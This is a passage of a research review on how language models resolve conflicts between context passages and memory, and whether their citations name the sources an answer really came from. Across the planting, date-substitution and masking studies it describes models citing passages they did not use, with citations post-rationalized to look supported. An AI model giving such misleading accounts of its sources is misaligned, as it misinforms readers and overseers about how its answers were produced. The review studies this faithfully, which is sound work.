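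*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) also varied how wrong the passage was. It used 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and recent news, and altered the answer in each supporting document by different amounts. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%.

Models accepted small errors in a document more often than large ones. For example, GPT-4o answered 20 mg when asked, without a document, for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic. It accepted the correct document's figure of 30 mg and also a false figure of 45 mg, but it answered 20 mg again when the document said 300 mg. Models were also more likely to accept the document's answer when they had assigned a low probability to their own.

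More recent models can follow the text they are given even more closely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each prompt began with one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 98.4% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 99.1%.

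Even without the false sentence, the models got many of these questions wrong. GPT-5.5 answered 62% correctly and Claude 52%. But knowing the answer made little difference in a variant where the prompt quoted the model's earlier answer back to it. Claude gave the false answer to 93.2% of the questions it had originally got right and 95.4% of those it had got wrong.

The scoring searched each response for the false name, so it may have counted some responses that mentioned the name only to correct it. The rates are also hard to compare with GPT-4o's 60.8%, because Wu and colleagues used longer documents and included absurd errors, which models often reject. The difference therefore doesn't show that newer models follow their context more.

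### What tips the balance

Changing the instructions had the largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's experiments. All five models gave the false answer every time when they were instructed to use only the document. GPT-5.5 gave it only 6.1% of the time when the prompt instead called for the model's own knowledge and included a warning that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer in several conditions. The last column comes from a smaller test of 100 questions.

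| Model | Sentence and question only | Model has already answered, obscure facts | Model has already answered, famous facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

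For the two middle columns, the model first answered the question from memory and then received the false sentence in a second message. This made most models more likely to keep their answer, particularly on famous facts. Memory may not be the only reason, because the first answer is now part of the context and the model may just be staying consistent with it. But consistency alone wouldn't explain why models kept their answers more often on famous facts.

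It is less clear which facts models generally hold to when the evidence contradicts them. Jeripity Venkata found that a subject's popularity on Wikipedia predicted resistance, but the number of edits to its entry in a related database did not. Augenstein reports that models were hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that these traits predicted resistance better than popularity did. These findings may be compatible, because questions such as who directed a film have answers that rarely change, so they reveal little about unstable facts. When Fouilhé and colleagues asked 31 open models about capitals, they found the popularity effect in 17, but not in Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested.

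Larger models in their study gave memorised answers more often, partly because small models had memorised fewer facts. Post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant, had no consistent effect. On questions about capitals, it raised the share of memorised answers by 41.4 percentage points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 and lowered it by 10 points in Qwen3.

A fuller passage is usually more persuasive than a bare statement. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on the false claim. This made the false answer more probable in all 31 models, by a median of 0.19. To separate the effect of content from that of length, they also put unrelated prose about plant cells between the false sentence and the question. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, 128 tokens of this filler raised the share of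 false answers from 29% to 93%, so a persuasive passage was not needed. In other model families the filler often lowered the share, by as much as 38.8 points, so the content of the fuller passage probably did matter for those models.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested how a passage's plausibility interacts with the instructions. They first asked each model the same question in several ways to establish its own answer, and then gave it a passage that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. If a model's answer was that a boulder had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible alternative was Mars's gravity and an absurd one was a dance party.

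GPT-5.2, told to use only its own knowledge, scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the contradiction was absurd and 33.7% when it was plausible. This is much worse than GPT-5.5's result in the table above, but the difference between the models may not be the main reason. Jeripity Venkata's prompt warned about errors and included a single invented sentence, while Sun and colleagues took their plausible contradictions from real passages, on questions with more than one defensible answer. Telling a model to ignore a document may work well if the document only states a falsehood, but badly if it is a convincing source.

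GPT-5.2 also had trouble following the opposite instruction, to answer only from the passage. It scored about 31 points lower when the passage was absurd than when it matched the model's beliefs. Adding an explanation of the contradiction made the models rely more on the passage, but repeating the passage until the prompt was equally long worked about as well or better. Part of the explanation's apparent effect may therefore come from the extra text.

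Conflict between the passage and the model's memory mattered much less when the task was only to copy a sentence from the passage. Similarly, *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) found that when models turned structured data into sentences, false data lowered the quality of the output by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, as rated by the model Kimi K3. With another model as the judge, the effect was three to four times higher. Models can evidently restate evidence that contradicts their memory without much difficulty, even though such contradictions can change how they answer a question. An accurate copy of a passage in a shallow chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that the answer came from the passage.

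### Keeping an answer and changing it

A model that ignores the evidence and always gives the same answer would do perfectly on a test that only rewords the evidence, so a useful test also needs edits that should change the answer. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of edit to test an agent that searches for passages, reads them and checks claims before answering. They had built the agent from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and trained it by counterfactual replay, which means returning to a saved point in an earlier attempt, trying a different action and comparing the results. They used the edits only for testing.

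The agent gave the right answer after 92.2% of paraphrases and 93.8% of edits that added an irrelevant sentence. When edits changed the meaning, the agent responded correctly only 69.4% of the time on average. It did best on edits that deleted necessary evidence (74.8%) and worst on edits that changed the scope of a statement, such as replacing "none" with "not all" (62.3%). The other agents showed a similar gap, so the training method probably didn't cause it.

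In one example, the original evidence was that Nila Voss had founded an observatory. In the edited version, she had *funded* it and Tomas Reed had founded it. The agent changed its answer to Reed and cited the right sentence. Another agent, trained on similar replays with a different method, still answered Voss.

But an agent can respond to an edit and still fail. In another example, "None of the six sensors passed calibration" became "Not all of the six sensors passed calibration". The agent changed its answer to say that some sensors had passed, although all six may still have failed. The 69.4% figure counts only correct responses, so it probably understates how often the evidence affected the answer. The 92.2% figure for paraphrases may overstate this, because the agent could succeed by repeating its old answer.

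### Evidence that the stated answer does not reflect

A model can also process the evidence and still give an answer that contradicts it. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, examined this with 80 questions about cause and effect in which the evidence in the prompt goes against common sense. For example, a prompt might describe a world where smoking prevents lung cancer and then ask what effect smoking has there.

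One study compared each model's yes/no answer with the output of a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt. The probe was trained only on questions where the evidence agreed with common sense. On the 80 questions where the evidence contradicted common sense, the probe recovered the answer supported by the evidence at least 96.9% of the time in each of eight open models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models' own answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time, no better than guessing, and the gap persisted in larger models.

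A probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model uses it. Ding and Zhang tested for use by removing the relevant direction from the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On 30 pairs of ordinary questions with cause and effect swapped, this eliminated 96% of the difference between the model's outputs for the two versions, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. However, pushing the activations along the relevant direction didn't reliably change the model's yes/no answers, so that direction seems to contribute to the computation without controlling the result.

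The probe's accuracy should also be treated with some caution. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the labels it learned to predict were partly confounded with question format, and probes trained on one wording averaged only 67% on other wordings.

A simpler result doesn't depend on the probe. On the questions that went against common sense, Qwen2.5-7B was right 26.3% of the time when asked for a plain yes or no, and 98.8% of the time when asked to choose between two options that stated the causal relationship in opposite directions. The evidence was the same in both cases, so a yes/no test would not have shown the model's ability to use it.

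## Do citations name the passages the answer came from?

Even when an answer depends on the passages in the prompt, its citation may point to a passage the answer didn't come from, because the system's choice of which passage to cite may have little to do with how the model arrived at the answer.

### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

Some systems write the whole answer first and then look for passages that support each sentence. Others write the citations along with the text, so the model produces "Berlin" and the marker for document 1 in a single pass. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) call the first method post-hoc citation and the second generation-time citation.

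Post-hoc citation can't report where an answer came from, because the step that chooses the citations works only from the finished text and a set of passages. It picks the passage that fits a sentence best, and it would pick the same one whether the model had read the fact there, read it elsewhere or remembered it. In some systems the search for passages begins only after the model has answered, so the cited passage can't have influenced the answer at all. In others the model reads some passages before it answers, and a second search finds the ones to cite. Such a citation may happen to name a passage the model used, but only by coincidence. Wallat and colleagues call both designs unfaithful by design. (ContextCite also runs after the answer is finished, but it reruns the model to measure what each sentence contributed, so this objection doesn't apply to it.)

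Post-hoc citation often does well on other measures. Saxena and colleagues compared four post-hoc methods with four generation-time methods, nearly all of them built on Llama-3.1-8B. On ALCE, a benchmark of questions that require cited answers, the most advanced post-hoc method found 75% of the sources it should have cited, against 37% for its generation-time counterpart. On FEVER, a collection of claims to verify, the generation-time method scored higher on correctness (94% against 75%) but found only 27% of the sources, against 74%. Saxena and colleagues recommend starting with post-hoc citation in high-stakes settings, which is sensible if readers mainly want something to check a claim against. But the scores come from comparing citations with a list of the right sources, so they don't measure whether the model used those sources to write its answer.

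A model that cites while writing could in principle use any internal trace that remains of where it got the answer. It could also compare the words it has just written with the passages in its prompt, as a post-hoc system does.

### Planting words from the answer

Wallat and colleagues designed a test for this kind of matching. They reasoned that irrelevant additions to the context should not change a faithful citation, provided the answer stays the same. They tested Command R+, a 2024 model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to give cited answers, on questions that people had typed into a search engine. The test has four steps:

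1. The model answers a question from five documents and cites them. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it named Carl Weathers and cited documents 1 and 2.
2. The experimenters copy the cited words to the end of a different document. Here they added "Carl Weathers" to an article on Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered document in its context.
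4. The experimenters check whether the model cites the altered document for the same words.

In this example it did. Command R+ again named Carl Weathers, and it now cited the article on Nixon's speech as well as documents 1 and 2.

| Where the words went | Trials | Answers that repeated the words | Altered document cited | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random document | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
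| Document judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Document cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The rates count only answers that repeated the original words, because the citations for two different statements can't be compared.

Command R+ cited 57% of the altered documents in Wallat and colleagues' test. Their conclusion that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness overstates this result, because most of the model's ordinary citations were never tested against an altered document. The model also cited about three documents per statement on average, so it could add the altered document without dropping the others. If it had learned about Carl Weathers from document 1, its citation of that document was faithful in both runs, and only the new citation was baseless.

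The test assumes that the altered documents don't contain the claim. To check this, Wallat and colleagues took the cases in which the model had cited an altered document and gave the model only that document. It produced the original statement in only 14% to 21% of these cases. But when given all the documents it had originally cited, it did so in only about 38% of cases, far less often than they had expected. The altered documents were therefore nearly half as effective as the real sources. Possible explanations are that the model already knew many of the answers and that a planted name works as a hint.

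Command R+ may also be unusually prone to post-rationalization. Cohere's procedure has the model choose relevant documents, choose which of them to cite, write an answer without citations, and then write it again with citations. Wallat and colleagues class this as citing while writing, but the model already has a finished draft in its context when it adds the citations.

### A control without planted words

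Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in September 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model. Their prompt requires every sentence to end with exactly one citation. Qwen doesn't mark which words a citation covers, so they copy whichever four consecutive words in the sentence have the most letters in total.

In their example about the Joker, the model first cites the article on Heath Ledger. The experimenters then add "Heath Ledger plays the" to another of the five passages, a plot summary of an episode from a Batman television series. The model writes the same sentence again but now cites the plot summary, even though the article on Ledger is still in the prompt.

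A citation might also move for reasons unrelated to the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate at which the model cites the same passage in a prompt that is identical except for those words:

attributable rate = P(passage cited | words planted) − P(passage cited | words not planted)

If the experimenters plant the words in a passage that the model hadn't cited, the second term is zero. Removing the words restores the original prompt, and because the model always picks its most probable next token, it repeats its original answer, which didn't cite the passage for this sentence. The raw rate therefore equals the attributable rate.

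Swapping in a passage from another question could itself attract a citation, so a control without planted words has to be measured. In that control, the four models that Khan and Bhuyan tested cited the borrowed passage in only 17 of 7,625 records, or 0.2%.

The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites for a different sentence. Suppose the original answer cites passage 2 in its first sentence and passage 5 in its second, and the experimenters plant words from the first sentence in passage 5. If they count a citation of passage 5 anywhere in the new answer, they will usually find one, because the original answer already cited it. The high raw rates for this version are therefore meaningless. Subtracting the control rate of 100% makes them negative, because editing the passage sometimes made the model drop a citation it would otherwise have kept.

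The problem disappears if a citation counts only when it follows the sentence the planted words came from, because the control rate then falls to almost zero. The table gives the attributable rates for Qwen2.5-7B, in percentage points.

| Question set | Uncited passage | Passage from another question | Already cited passage, any citation counts | Already cited passage, same sentence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
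| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 10.8 | −15.9 | 13.0 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 4.4 | −21.1 | 13.0 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 7.6 | −18.0 | 19.7 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 2.1 | −10.4 | 10.6 |

Only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate in the last column. Wallat and colleagues say they checked citations for the original statement, which is the stricter scoring method, so the control doesn't invalidate their 55%.

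The rates depend heavily on the set of questions. Planting in uncited passages had the least effect on RAGTruth, which uses web pages and produces longer answers. The other three sets draw on Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which of these differences matters, and they warn against treating the rate from one set of questions as a property of the model.

### From 57% to 14%

Both studies used questions from Natural Questions and planted words in uncited passages, but the rate was 57% for Command R+ and 14% for Qwen2.5-7B. The models differ in size and training, and the studies used different procedures.

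Part of the gap arises because Khan and Bhuyan include every record, whereas Wallat and colleagues discard answers that don't repeat the planted words. Dividing the 273 citations by all 702 trials gives 39%, which is a lower bound because some of the discarded answers may also have cited the altered document. Khan and Bhuyan object to the filter because the four words reappear in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody has planted them, so their reappearance shows only that the model repeated itself.

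The limit on citations probably explains more of the gap. Command R+ could add the altered document to its list of citations, while Qwen could cite it only by dropping its original citation. A Qwen answer that would have cited both passages if allowed might well count as unmoved.

The studies also chose the uncited passages differently. Command R+ had already identified its passages as relevant, so a few matching words may have been enough to make it cite them. Qwen's were just among the top five search results. The rates for random passages, 12% for Command R+ and 10.8% for Qwen, fit this explanation, because we would expect a larger difference if Command R+ were much more easily misled by matching words in general. But the studies inserted random passages differently, and neither varied one factor at a time, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed to the gap.

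### Agents rewarded for correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Other groups had built these from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning, with rewards mainly for reaching the right answer. Training an agent to find answers in documents might also make it better at citing the documents it used.

The agents showed no detectable improvement over the original model. On Natural Questions, their rates for uncited passages were 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%, against 14.0% for the original model. The only statistically significant difference was an increase on RAGTruth, where R-Search's rate was 5.9%, 3.0 points above the original model's (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). That difference was smaller and not significant under two other ways of running or scoring the test.

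The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points. On Natural Questions, that would mean halving the rate, so the study could have missed a smaller improvement. The agents had also been trained to search several times before answering, but in this test they received five fixed passages and couldn't search. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, and the questions it skipped may have been the hardest to cite correctly.

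The result is still unsurprising, because the rewards don't depend on which passage an agent cites. An agent that finds the right answer loses no reward for citing the wrong passage.

### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that their results could also come from the model obeying its prompt, which tells it to answer using only the numbered passages. After planting, the altered passage does contain some of the answer's words, so the model may cite it for that reason. Khan and Bhuyan haven't checked by hand how often this explanation fits.

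It fits the Ledger example quite well, since a passage about Batman and the Joker that breaks off after "Heath Ledger plays the" comes close to stating the answer, and a hurried person might also accept it as a source. It doesn't fit the Carl Weathers example, because a bare name at the end of a presidential address gives no information about *Rocky*. Random passages are therefore better evidence of superficial matching than relevant ones. The rates for random passages are lower on all four question sets, but still well above the control.

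Superficial matching can't fully explain how models choose citations, either. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) compares the model Gemma-4-26B with a standard search formula that ranks passages by shared words. When the answer and the right passage had many words in common, both put that passage first 88.6% of the time. When they had few in common, Gemma did so 64% of the time and the formula 49%. A model can evidently use more than wording to judge which passage supports an answer. This makes its citations more likely to be correct, but it doesn't show that the answer came from the cited passages.

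The main weakness of the planting test is that it examines how the model chose the citation but not how it got the answer. Qwen may have learned from the article on Ledger that he played the Joker, and then chosen a citation marker by looking for matching words. In that case, the original citation pointed to the true source, even though planting four words was enough to change it. Conversely, a model might answer from memory, cite the article because it gives the best support, and keep that citation when someone plants words elsewhere. It would pass the test even though its citation was post-rationalized.

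A moved citation is good evidence that the marker doesn't reliably identify the answer's source, but much weaker evidence that the original answer came from memory.

### Changing the fact instead

To find out where the answer came from, an experimenter has to change the fact itself. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) adapt the substitution test to cited answers. They change a number in the passages that also appears in the answer, usually a year, and classify the claim as coming from memory if the model repeats the original number.

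On 800 questions per model, the share of such claims among the Qwen2.5 models ranged from 1.2% with 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% with 14 billion. It was 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. For example, when the edited passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, Qwen2.5-7B gave the true date, 1037, but still cited two of the passages.

The models usually cited a passage even when a claim came from memory and had no source in the passages. Qwen2.5-7B did so for all 35 of its claims from memory, and Llama for 66 of its 70. The models cited passages at similar rates (96% and 98%) for claims that followed the passages, so the presence of a citation is almost no help in judging whether the model used the context.

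The percentages depend on how far the experimenters move the date. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of claims from memory was 4.6% when the false year was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the test partly measures resistance to implausible evidence. As in other substitution tests, the edit can also make a model switch between its memory and the passage. Of the 220 claims for which Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right number without passages, 191 followed the false number. The test can't show how many of those 191 the model had taken from memory when the passages were accurate.

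Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read "2016" in the title of an article on the 2016 Olympics. That version of the test gave a rate of 18.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, more than twice the corrected figure.

In about a quarter of its answers, the largest Qwen model gave the false number from the passages but added the true one and a warning that the source seemed wrong. The smaller models almost never did this. Such an answer shows the reader both the passage's number and the one the model produced from memory, which a citation alone can't do.

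Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying claims made from memory, on any of the six models. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so the software finds no mismatch. This is a good argument about ordinary use, but it doesn't explain their result, because the passages in their test no longer contained the number that the model gave. A checker that compared dates carefully should have caught that. The result probably has more to do with how badly these checkers handle numbers.

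The paper's best method compares the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the passages in the prompt. If the passages make little difference, the model probably knew the number already. This worked moderately well for telling claims made from memory from those based on the passages, but a model can know a fact and still take it from the passages. At best, 45% of the claims the method flagged as coming from memory really did, so most of its warnings would be false alarms.

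### Patching a model's activations

The tests so far compare only outputs. With open models, researchers can also intervene in the computation. A language model processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and a block called an MLP, which transforms the information at each token. The numbers these parts produce are called activations.

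Activation patching copies some of these numbers from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one component's output with the saved version. If this shifts the model's answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for every component shows which ones carry that information.

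Suppose a model cites a document in one run and not in another. Copying an activation from the citing run into the other tests whether that activation is sufficient to produce the citation. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the original activation was necessary. If the citation requires two components together, restoring either one alone won't produce it, but disrupting either one will prevent it. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one will produce the citation, but disrupting only one may seem to have no effect.

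Patching reveals only what differs between the two prompts. Patching between the Colosseum and Louvre prompts can't show which components detect that the answer should be a place, because that is the same in both.

### How Llama decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, used patching to study inline citations in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024. They gave the model each question twice, once with a one-sentence document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated sentence of the same form. For the capital of Uganda, the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The instructions were to cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation.

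After the answer, the model either opens a square bracket to begin a citation or ends the sentence with a full stop. Van Dort and Heuss took the difference between the model's raw scores for these two tokens as its preference for citing, and measured how much of the change between the runs a patch reproduced:

score = (patched − unrelated) / (relevant − unrelated)

If the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the unrelated one, a patch that raises it from −2 to 1 restores 3 of the 6 points of difference, so it scores 0.5.

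The most striking effect occurred at the word "Uganda" in the question. Copying the activation at this word from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question is the same in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model marks the word as having already appeared in the document. An MLP in a very early layer processes the name where it first occurs, and attention then passes the result to its second occurrence in the question. If so, the decision to cite depends heavily on whether the document and the question name the same thing.

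Many attention heads and MLPs affect whether the model cites, especially in layers 10 to 20 of its 32, and no single component controls it. Disrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. We would expect this pattern if several conditions must hold at once before the model cites.

Van Dort and Heuss then strengthened or weakened the components they had found. Multiplying the outputs of the components that promote citing by 1.2 produced over 90% of the citations the model had wrongly left out, with almost no effect on its answers. Multiplying the outputs of the necessary components by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations and slightly reduced accuracy.

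These interventions confirm that the components affect citing, but they mainly change how much the model cites rather than correct its mistakes. When van Dort and Heuss applied one setting to the whole set of questions, strengthening the components produced more correct citations but also more unwarranted ones. On 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several documents, the intervention raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

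### The answer token and the untested case

Van Dort and Heuss found that the activation at the answer itself, here the word "Kampala", was not among the most decisive influences on whether Llama cited a document. Signals from earlier in the text come together at that word in the later layers, and we might expect the decision to depend on the activation there if Llama cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that a separate process, running in parallel with the one that produces the answer, decides whether to cite.

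The evidence for this is indirect. The researchers didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they couldn't check whether answering and citing share components. An answer might also depend on the document through activations at other words, such as the marked "Uganda", which would connect the answer and the citation even if the answer token played only a small role.

The unrelated sentences concerned different subjects, so the relevant document differed from them both in naming Uganda and in giving its capital. Patching can't fully separate the effects of these two differences. Adding a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital, such as "Kenya is a neighbour of Uganda", would help. If the model also cited that document after answering "Kampala", this would be strong evidence that it relies on matching names. If it didn't, a matching name would be only one of several conditions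 for citing a document, as the scattered components suggest.

The study also covers only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and the patching used a single sentence template. The planting test examines which passage a model cites, but this study put only one document in the prompt, so it could test only whether the model cited it. The measure can't always distinguish a component that promotes citations from one that delays the full stop.

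In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) studied how models produce the answer, which van Dort and Heuss did not. They patched three small open models, including Llama-3-8B, on questions with passages edited so that the model answered either from the passage or from memory. The two kinds of answer relied on largely different components. Disrupting about ten attention heads was enough to suppress answers from the passage, while answers from memory involved more than 30 heads and depended more on MLPs.

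Basu and colleagues also found individual attention heads that attend to the place in the passage where the answer appears. These heads are accurate enough to generate citations without any extra computation. But they attended strongly to that place even when the model answered from memory. A citation based on them would usually be correct, and it would look the same whether or not the model had used the passage. This is a plausible mechanism for post-rationalization, although Basu and colleagues didn't test whether models rely on these heads when writing their own citations.

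A more direct test would map both processes in the same model and check whether disrupting the components that extract the answer from a passage also stops the model from citing that passage. If the model still cited the passage while answering from memory, its citations would not depend on using it. Van Dort and Heuss leave this test to future work.

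## Does hiding what a model cites change its answer?

To test directly whether a model's answer needed the evidence it cited, researchers can hide that evidence and ask the question again. Planting words and patching activations show only how the model picks a citation. Hiding the cited evidence measures comprehensiveness for evidence the model itself named, and requires no human annotation. The most thorough test of this kind used video, where a citation points to a region of the picture.

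### Blacking out the cited regions

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, trained small video-language models, mostly versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to cite evidence in every step of their chains of thought. Each step contains a sub-question, its answer, a span of time and the coordinates of a box. The test, from November 2026, uses 16 frames of each video and has three runs:

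1. The model writes a chain and an answer for the original video, and the experimenters record the boxes it cites.
2. They black out those boxes, and the model writes a new chain and a new answer.
3. They restore the video, black out boxes of the same sizes at random positions on the same frames, and the model answers again.

The flip rate is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong. The cite gap compares the flip rates of the last two runs:

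cite gap = flip rate (cited boxes hidden) − flip rate (random boxes hidden)

The random boxes are a matched control, since they hide the same area at the same moments.

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy tested models on two sets of questions about videos. The first set, CLEVRER, uses computer-generated videos of colliding objects. In one question, a model had to judge whether colliding with a red cube caused a rubber sphere to hit a green cube. Blacking out the regions the model cited flipped its answer, while blacking out equal regions elsewhere did not. The second set, NExT-QA, uses real videos. When asked what a baby does as a dog walks away, one model correctly cited the baby in three frames, but blacking out all three cited regions did not change its answer.

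These examples are typical. For one model trained on both datasets, hiding the cited boxes flipped 16.5% of correct answers on CLEVRER, while hiding random boxes flipped 7.7%, a cite gap of 0.089 before rounding. The same model's rates on NExT-QA were 2.8% and 2.5%, a gap of 0.003. Pooled over five models per dataset, the flip rates were 9.7% for cited boxes and 4.5% for random boxes on CLEVRER, and 2.3% and 2.1% on NExT-QA.

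Some answers to NExT-QA questions don't depend on the video, which could have hidden a larger effect. When every frame was blacked out, only 29% of correct answers became wrong, compared with 48% on CLEVRER. But the cite gap was also small among the answers that did need the video (4.5% against 3.9%). The models also judged each proposed answer separately, and a correct "no" to a wrong proposal rarely changes. When the proposed answer was right, the gap was 0.007 on NExT-QA and 0.050 on CLEVRER.

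The NExT-QA boxes are also large, so the random boxes covered nearly 40% of the cited area on average. This overlap could shrink the gap, but the gap was no larger in cases without any overlap.

### Hiding the object on every frame

A NExT-QA chain of thought typically cites two frames, but the objects it names are visible in an average of 14 of the 16 frames. If a box hides a baby in the two cited frames, the baby is still visible to the model in the others. The same problem arises when two passages state the same fact and only one is hidden.

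Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy therefore ran an entity-track test on two of the models. They used software that locates objects from descriptions to search all 16 frames for everything the chain named, then blacked out every match along with the cited boxes. As a control, they hid boxes of the same sizes elsewhere on the same frames. CLEVRER's annotations identify the decisive objects, so a similar test could remove those objects from the whole video.

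| Videos | What the experimenters hid | Correct answers flipped | Flipped by the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER | Cited boxes | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| CLEVRER | Decisive objects, every frame | 56.3% | 6.7% |
| NExT-QA | Cited boxes | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| NExT-QA | Named objects, every frame | 10.2% | 5.5% |

So the answers to NExT-QA questions depended more on the named objects than on the boxes that pointed to them. The effect remained when the control boxes mostly landed on other objects, so it doesn't just reflect a difference between objects and background. The CLEVRER figures suggest that hiding the cited boxes also understates how much answers depend on the objects there, although the decisive objects were identified from annotations rather than the models' citations.

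It is less certain that redundancy explains all of the small cite gap on NExT-QA. If it did, the gap should grow when the citations cover more of the frames that show the object, but this happened in only one of the five models. The new chains offer some support for redundancy. After the experimenters blacked out a cited box, the models cited the same box again in only 14% to 17% of steps and usually chose another box on the same frame. But even when the experimenters blacked out random boxes and the answer didn't change, the models repeated the original citation in only 52% to 55% of steps, so their citations were unstable anyway.

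### Boxes in the right place

The usual check on citations of this kind is whether the box surrounds the object that the step names. The models passed this check on both sets of videos. On CLEVRER, 76% to 78% of boxes from the models trained on its chains matched the named object. On NExT-QA, 60% to 62% of boxes matched the object that the software found, compared with 17% to 19% of random boxes of the same size. These scores did not show that the cite gaps differed by more than a factor of ten, because a box can surround the right object whether or not the answer depends on it. Even when every NExT-QA box in a chain was in the right place, the gap was at most 0.011.

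(The check is also somewhat generous. The same kind of software had produced the training boxes, and a person who inspected 301 steps found the box on the object in only 52%.)

The result on NExT-QA is unsurprising given how the models learned to cite. A larger model wrote the training chains after seeing the correct answer. Each chain appeared twice in the training data, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, so the steps could not determine which answer to accept. In a sample of 100 chains, 92 only located and described things, with steps such as "Where is the white dog?" Nothing in the training made the answer depend on the boxes. The CLEVRER chains, by contrast, came from programs that compute the answer from the objects and events in the scene. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy can't separate the effect of this difference from the effects of redundancy and the citation format.

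A model can also have a positive cite gap when its boxes are in the wrong place. One model, trained only on NExT-QA chains, had a gap of 0.030 on CLEVRER, even though just 15% of its boxes matched the object they named. CLEVRER scenes are sparse, so random boxes mostly hide empty floor, while even a misplaced citation may hide something important. When the random box covered another object, this model's gap fell to 0.007, not distinguishable from zero. The other four models still had gaps.

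### Models that write no chain

Hiding the annotated evidence in CLEVRER tests whether a model depends on it, even if the model cites nothing. The gaps were 0.062 to 0.094 for models that write chains, 0.063 for the untrained model, and 0.067 to 0.119 for models trained to answer without a chain. Models that write no chain depended on this evidence at least as much, so a positive cite gap does not by itself show that the chain directed the model to the right evidence.

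The cite gap shows that the answer depends on part of the input, but not whether the effect passed through the written chain. Testing that requires editing the chain itself, which Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy did not do. They also didn't run the entity-track test on a model without a chain, so its result doesn't show whether the effect passed through the chain either.

The study covers only models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and all of its NExT-QA results come from one base model. It never shows a model the cited regions alone, so it doesn't test whether they are sufficient for the answer.

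### Citations compared with measured influence

The cite gap compares citations with random parts of the input. *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, first released April 2026) also compared citations with the parts that another method had identified as influential. It tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B, three open models that accept text, images, audio and video.

Their method, OmniTrace, uses attention, the weights that determine how much each new token draws on every earlier position in the input. It divides the input into sources, such as one second of video or one passage of a document, and adds up the attention that each source receives:

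score of a source = sum over the answer's tokens and the source's positions of the attention between them

The attention values are averages over the last third of the model's layers. Adding them up matters for video because each second occupies hundreds of positions, each receiving very little attention. The calculation requires access to the model's internals but no extra runs.
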